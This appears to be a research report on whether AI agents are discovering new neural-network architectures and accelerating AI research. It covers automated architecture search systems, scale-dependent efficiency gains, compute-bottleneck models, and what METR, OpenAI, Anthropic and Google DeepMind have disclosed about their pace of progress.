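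The agents also designed rules for cleaning about 670 billion tokens of training data, mostly scientific and technical text. A model with 3 billion weights averaged 44.1 on 18 benchmarks when trained on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text, compared with 40.2 when trained on the original text. This gain is about four times that of the best new architecture, but the benchmarks were different and the data test used nearly 80 times as much compute. The same system also rewrote GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. A model with 14 billion weights trained with one of the new versions solved 80% of the problems in a set from a mathematics contest, up from 67.5% with the original method. Patel and Han's experiment on data and model recipes was consistent with these results.

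Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the only system in this section whose work has reached a leading model. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that improve results on an automatic test. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that this piece took up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a standard program for computing attention. Both changes made the model's existing arithmetic faster without changing its architecture.

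### Size and credit

The projects differ a great deal in how far anyone has tested the results.

| System | Starting point | Largest test | Best reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNAS | a description of each task | one 11 GB graphics card | best result on 11 of 17 tasks |
| Auto-Research Arena | transformer, 50 million weights | about the same size, one hour | loss lower by 0.073 at equal compute |
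| Genesys | five human designs | 350 million weights | 0.03 points over a transformer |
| autoresearch | nanochat | a model on the level of GPT-2 | 18% less training time in two rounds |
| ASI-Arch | DeltaNet | 1.3 billion weights | 0.97 points over DeltaNet |
| AIRA-Compose | known operations | up to 3 billion weights | 3.8% better accuracy than Llama 3.2 |
| AlphaEvolve | Google's own code | Gemini | 1% less training time |

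None of these designs is close to as large an advance as the transformer. Several work on a range of language tasks, but only AIRA-Compose reports a gain that grows with scale, and it tested only a narrow span of scales. Only AlphaEvolve's design is in use at the largest scale, and it changed the architecture least. ASI-Arch's final test used roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, about 35 times the compute used to train the smaller 2017 transformer and perhaps a millionth of what a leading model needs now.

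People chose the problem and the measure of success every time. The instructions in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), another recent system, are typical: an agent must produce "clearly distinct" designs, while the task, test and metric stay fixed. Agents proposed the designs, mainly by recombining known parts, and did almost all the testing, though Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times. Both people and automatic scores helped identify promising designs; in ASI-Arch, the scores did most of the sorting and people picked the five finalists. As far as is publicly known, nobody has found any of the results promising enough to pay for a large training run.

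Under this report's rule, ASI-Arch's best design already counts as a minor machine discovery, because agents proposed it and it was selected mainly by automatic scores. So these systems can be the main source of an advance. They haven't found a large one, but they have had little chance to. ASI-Arch used older models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and about 830 GPU-days, fewer chip-days than the Primer search of 2021. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs took about 580 GPU-days. In April 2026, METR knew of no public case of agents working on this kind of task at large scale, and described the likely return on a much bigger budget as essentially unknown.

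## Whether small experiments can reveal a large advance

AI agents' main advantage over people is that they can try thousands of ideas. That helps only if a small experiment predicts how an idea will perform in a large model. If the best designs look ordinary until someone trains a very large model, even thousands of agents will have to wait for the same large training runs as a few people would.

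### The transformer at a tiny scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one part at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

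The gains were small. SwiGLU gave a factor of 1.17, a newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44, and rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it gave the largest gain, 1.87. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures gave an expected loss of a factor of 3.55 from undoing four of the changes at once, but the fitted loss was only 1.33. The total gain at this scale was only a factor of 7.9, even including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

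So the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. It was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for one with older parts put back, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the modern transformer's gives a compute-efficiency gain of

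$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

At about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated curves imply a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM. The gain from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text also depends on scale, and is 3.7-fold at that budget. The other changes the team counted give a combined 2.6-fold gain. The product is roughly 3,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying.

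The total is much less certain than the finding that most of it depends on scale. Epoch AI objected to the study's first version because its LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP while its conclusions extended to 10²³ FLOP. In the current version, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 when the gap between the two exponents changes by a quarter. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs carefully, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

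A gain can grow with scale and still be obvious in a small test. At about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a modern chip performs in about four seconds, the LSTM already needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, a gap that any agent comparing the two would have noticed. Gundlach and colleagues worry more about designs that do worse than their rivals in small models but better in large ones.

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm, including the transformer, mixture-of-experts models, and letting attention heads share keys and values. A reader replied that researchers first demonstrated all three with about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is roughly an hour's work for one chip today and about a ten-millionth of the compute in a leading training run. The reader also pointed out that sharing keys and values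 was never supposed to lower the loss, which is what Josephson's team measured, and that simple arithmetic predicts the memory it saves.

The reader is right about these three cases, but they are weak evidence of what small experiments miss. Researchers in 2017 could find only the advances that showed up with the compute they had. If some design needed 10²⁴ FLOP to show an advantage, nobody would have found it, so it wouldn't be on any list of great advances.

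### A fault that the loss doesn't show

A small test can undervalue a change such as rescaling the queries and keys, which steadies the training of large models but barely changes a small model's loss. Raschka, in *QK-Norm*, describes it as a seemingly negligible addition that has become popular. It addresses a problem that appeared in an image transformer with 22 billion parameters, where the attention scores grew until softmax gave nearly all the weight to a single position and training failed.

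Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced a training failure of large models in small ones, which take less compute to study. They did this by raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The fix used in large models also worked in the small ones. The team then tracked how the largest attention score rose with model size, predicted that a bigger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and trained one that did.

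So the necessary information was in the small models' attention scores, but not in their loss. The researchers knew to look there because large runs had already failed. An agent with only small models and a target loss would have had no reason to raise the learning rate until training failed.

### Two invented changes

A search that relies on small experiments can favor the wrong change, as this invented example shows. Change A makes training 1.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP but gives no benefit at 10²⁵. Change B makes training only 0.95 times as efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP but three times as efficient at 10²⁵. The table assumes that each multiplier changes by a constant factor whenever compute rises tenfold.

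| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.36 | 0.78 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 10²¹ | 1.19 | 1.39 |
| 10²³ | 1.09 | 2.04 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A laboratory that tests every design at 10¹⁹ FLOP keeps A and discards B. It then trains its large model with A, which does nothing at that size, and never learns that B would have given a threefold gain. It can't avoid this by testing every design at full size, because one run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much compute as a million trials of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

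It could instead test each design at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and fit a trend. The two smaller trials add only 11% to the compute used. B loses all three comparisons, but by less as compute increases, and extending the trend to 10²⁵ FLOP suggests a threefold gain.

Noise makes this harder. If random variation throws each measured gain off by about 10%, the prediction for B at 10²⁵ FLOP has a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 8. Among 1,000 designs that make no difference at any size, about 80 would by chance have a predicted gain of 2 or more. B would reach that threshold about four times in five.

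The laboratory could then take every design that passed and retest it at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, where B starts to win outright. The whole search would use about 10²³ FLOP, which is ten times as much as testing 1,000 designs at 10¹⁹ FLOP alone, but 1% of the compute for the large run. If real gains followed straight lines like these, a laboratory that missed B would have done so mostly because it organised the search badly.

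Researchers have seen real trends bend in ways that resemble both A and B. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. It also cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain kept growing with compute. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

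Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had the highest training compute estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though many of the newest leading models have no estimate. This estimate is 94 times the 10²⁵ FLOP of the large run in the example, and B would be worth about 4.4 at that scale if its trend continued. ASI-Arch's first tests used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP each, so a trend fitted to tests of that size would have to hold across nearly ten orders of magnitude to reach GPT-6 Astra's scale.

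### A thousand times as many researchers

These limits are part of a wider argument that a shortage of compute will hold back automated AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* distinguishes several possible shortages, two of which matter most for architecture. A lab might lack the compute to run enough experiments, or it might find a good design but lack the compute to train a model large enough to benefit from it.

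Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the first shortage. They used a standard formula from economics in which research effort $F$ depends on research compute $K$ and labour $L$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much weight compute gets. The important number, $\sigma$, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. When $\sigma$ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. When it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do.

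Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between chips and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which have grown enormously. The price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, and using that price gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

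These estimates lead to very different predictions. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a laboratory gets 1,000 times as much labour with no extra compute. Its research effort would rise about 330-fold if $\sigma$ is 2.58, but not at all if $\sigma$ is zero.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, since it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

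The second version of the model includes a factor $x$ for how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can trust results from models trained with a thousandth of the frontier's compute, they can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one at the frontier, and $x$ is 1,000. A constant $x$ doesn't remove the bottleneck, even if $x$ is large. But if agents keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small models, $x$ keeps rising, and the number of useful experiments grows even with a fixed supply of chips.

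### Davidson's reply

Scale dependence suggests that past progress would have been slower without ever-larger training runs. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold up to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Progress might slow similarly if AI systems took over research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

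Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, thinks the slowdown would be small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts that bigger training runs inflate measured progress, but argues that how much they inflate it depends on how far apart the measurements are. Forethought's calculation covers many years of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much.

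Davidson illustrates this with invented figures. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. Measured in doublings of efficiency, progress is about a quarter slower at fixed compute, a much smaller slowdown than Forethought's long-run figures suggest.

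This is a good answer for the steady flow of ordinary improvements, provided that companies measure progress this way. It may still overestimate progress over a long period with fixed compute. Some of the improvements found in 2026 may have become worthwhile only because models had recently grown large enough to benefit from them. If models stopped growing, laboratories would use up those ideas and fewer new ones would become worthwhile, but a measurement taken in the first year wouldn't show the slowdown.

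The reply also concerns the average pace of progress, but the next architecture could be a single unusual design like B. Most of a laboratory's gains could be easy to detect in small models even if the largest was not.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, while training compute did not grow any faster. This is some evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour is nearly useless without more compute. Davidson thinks it leaves open the more moderate view that compute will limit the speed-up later, and the possibility that many good algorithms appear only at new scales.

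### The missing measurements

Davidson wants companies to publish the results of training a model with each year's methods and the previous year's compute. In Davidson's example, this costs a third as much as training the new flagship model, and a company that studies how its methods scale may already know the result. In the simulations in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI progress with fixed compute and human labour became self-sustaining 49% of the time. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, which suggests that the data Davidson wants would be useful.

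For architecture, knowing how often small tests have misled people would help more. A laboratory could list the changes that helped at 10²⁰ FLOP and report how many still helped in its largest models. It would also need to check the changes it rejected, which is harder because laboratories have little reason to use compute on designs that lost. It could choose 50 of these at random and train each with 100 times as much compute. If none improved much relative to the baseline, designs like B would probably be rare. If five did, laboratories would have good reason to search at several scales.

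Epoch AI suggests repeating experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues at larger scales, and studying what happens when researchers run short of compute. Outsiders can do only some of this. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that the AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions.

### What judgement can add

Human researchers can't train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP to check every idea either. They partly get around this by calculating some effects instead of testing for them. For example, a human or an AI agent can calculate that if eight attention heads share one set of keys and values, the model has to store only an eighth as many, whatever its size.

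Knowing what to measure and which disappointing results deserve another try is harder. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said in September that models still hold research back where they have worse judgement than people or can't check their own work well enough (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). People who have watched many large runs fail probably have an advantage here, although a laboratory could give its agents the records of those runs.

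Automation could make this judgement more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 10²⁶ FLOP a year for experiments. If 1,000 people share it equally, each gets 10²³, which is enough to see B's gain reach a factor of 2. A million agents would get only 10²⁰ each, and at that scale B looks slightly worse than A. The agents would do better to pool their compute, but then one of them, or a person, would have to choose which few designs get the large tests.

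Growth in compute has the opposite effect. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements more obvious, so researchers need less taste to spot them. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If small trials grew at the same rate, B would overtake A in about two years, even in a search that tested every design at only one size.

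## What the leading laboratories' records show so far

The companies that train the largest models can run tests at scales nobody else can afford, and they should know which changes went into each model and who suggested them. In the autumn of 2026, three of them made some of their records public. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to internal data, OpenAI published its pretraining loss, and Google DeepMind reported on its own pace of progress. Most of this material covers how fast models are improving, with much less on whose ideas improved them.

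### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest look by outsiders is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves.

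METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the METR team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to believe that the only change of pace was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*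 (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that one could argue this from public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

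Readers can't check this attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back details that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most useful part for judging AI's role in finding better designs. METR kept control of its own conclusions, so its judgement deserves some weight, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on that judgement more than would be ideal.

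Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version called it plausible that the factor was already above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing, but based this on its overall rate of progress and on future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

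### Reinforcement learning, hiring and a bigger model

nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024, had the same effect at Anthropic a year or so later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. If agents had since doubled the pace of a field that had already doubled once, the leading laboratory should now be moving at four times the original rate. Instead, each of the two laboratories has sped up once.

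This is a good argument, and it fits METR's view that something other than AI was important in late 2025. It explains less well why progress was still fast a year later. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have kept it going. METR believes roughly this, but its reasons are redacted.

The index data also fit other explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than the ones before it, followed by a steeper slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of the model. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them thought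 it was probably the biggest. Another favoured an explanation that appears in the report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

### Ten days in one

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her starting point is that models improve both because researchers find more efficient methods and because companies use more training compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two rates add up:

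$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{methods}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

Suppose compute and methods each contributed one unit a year before the speed-up, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If compute had mattered less, the factor would be closer to 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute are about equally important, and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten times, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days to work for each calendar day.

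In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain.

A calculation from the amount of code gave a lower number a few months earlier. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the method, assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, the researcher's total output then rises by

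$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The estimate depends little on how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, but it does depend on the new code being as valuable as the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that much padding, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimated gain to about 2. Kwa also mentions code people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that charts all the tasks in a project.

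Both calculations treat AI as extra labour. A researcher who gets ten days' work done in one could still be supplying every idea.

### Whose ideas they were

In one fairly direct statement, Anthropic credited people with the ideas behind a large improvement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's April announcement of Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified "to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed they had made the advances without much help from the models of the time. It did not say what the advances were, so they may have had nothing to do with architecture. It also admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

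In the same month, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in engineering, people still supply the goal, but Claude can work out the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It remains much worse at choosing goals in both areas.

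By Anthropic's figures, Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But "led" need not mean that Claude had the original idea. Judging by the company's description of Claude's strengths, Claude could lead a piece of work by planning and running it after a person had decided it was worth doing. Of the four jobs in a discovery, Claude would then be doing most of the testing and some of the proposing. Its share of the work could also contain far more, or far less, than a quarter of the important ideas.

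The speed of a laboratory's progress doesn't show whether its ideas come from people or AI. In an invented example, people at one laboratory have 200 ideas a year but time to test only 50, until agents take over the coding and the laboratory tests all 200. At a second laboratory, people have only 50 ideas a year and test them all, until agents start adding 150 of their own. If the ideas are equally good on average, both laboratories speed up by the same amount, even though people came up with every improvement at the first and AI came up with about three-quarters of those at the second.

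Anthropic fits the first pattern, at least in part. Coding up a single idea there could once take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff now test many more of their ideas with help from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

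### Thirteen OpenAI models

OpenAI's record bears more directly on architecture because it covers pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect and a better architecture would usually lower. Patel's argument also relies on this measurement. The company published loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code.

Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. After GPT-5.2, the loss began to drop quickly.

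Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that month the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the probability that a model typically gives to the right token rises by about 17% a year instead of 2%. They left one unreleased internal model out of the fit. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

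Part of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it, as Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the same code contains fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. With 10% fewer tokens, loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01 for a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden real progress in the flat part of the curve. But it happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall in 2026.

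### Two years of research at once

The dates fit gw's suggestion that OpenAI repaired its pretraining and then used two years of human research at once. The first model after the repair, known as Spud, appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, came five or six months later. By outside estimates, a very large training run takes three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last.

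OpenAI's figures on its agents mildly support this. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). Agents that failed at about three-quarters of these tasks in March are unlikely to have been the main cause of an improvement that had already begun, especially as the work behind it must have started months earlier. They could have contributed more to the later models. OpenAI says that Codex, its coding tool, contributed to insights about pretraining, but that could mean anything from suggesting an idea to plotting the results.

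Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI just trained bigger ones, but if they lie well below it, the method improved, though the improvement could be in the data or the training recipe rather than the architecture.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, makes OpenAI's look less puzzling. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll says part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. The two companies tested their models on different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and only roughly.

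### Why the measures disagree

OpenAI's loss bends sharply in early 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar METR index do not bend then. This is odd, because a model that predicts text much better should also do better on tests. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note on 5 December, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. According to Techkoll's summary, they suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. They suggest that loss captures only the first ability, while the indices reflect both.

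If that is right, the two abilities may have improved at different times. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models got much better at using long chains of reasoning while their loss hardly changed, as with GPT-4o and o3. In 2026 prediction improved quickly, and if the gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time, overall ability could have kept rising steadily. The researchers present this only as a possibility, and nobody has yet published separate measurements of the two abilities over time.

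### An avalanche in 2027

Pachocki expects the fall in loss to matter for AI research itself. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

The date follows fairly naturally from the recent trend. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February, but almost three years at the earlier rate. But if gw is right, the recent rate reflects a backlog that OpenAI can use up only once, and extending that rate into 2027 would be a mistake.

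The link between loss and abilities is less certain than the date. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mathematical ability appeared at a loss of about 0.76, but we can't infer from that at what loss the ability to invent better training methods will appear, or whether it depends mainly on loss at all. Pachocki's forecast is also about pretraining in general, so many advances in data selection and optimizers would fulfil it without a new architecture.

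Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This makes rapid progress in 2027 more plausible, although Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind put this down to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

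Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might be doing much of the work needed to keep progress at its usual rate, or Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind than the October report covered. But the October finding should count for more because it rests on measurements, unlike his later remark. The amount of code that AI writes is also weak evidence of faster progress, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use AI for a great deal of their programming, yet only Anthropic's measurements have shown a clear speed-up.

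### No named architecture

In these records, no laboratory credits an AI system with an architectural change. The closest public examples are AlphaEvolve, which found a faster matrix multiplication method for Gemini's training but did not change the architecture, and Codex, which played an unspecified role in OpenAI's pretraining insights.

The silence is only weak evidence that no such change exists. A laboratory whose agents had found a much better architecture would have strong commercial reasons to hide it, and Anthropic has already withheld far less specific information for such reasons. METR's finding is better evidence because its staff saw material that isn't public. If an AI system at Anthropic had devised and successfully tested a major new architecture on its own by October, METR could hardly have concluded that AI was not yet capable of highly significant autonomous contributions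 to the most important parts of training.

That conclusion is compatible with a shared discovery. A researcher could have given an agent the problem, the agent could have proposed a valuable new layer, and a person could then have chosen it for a large training run. METR would not count this as fully autonomous, and the public record would be the same as it is now.
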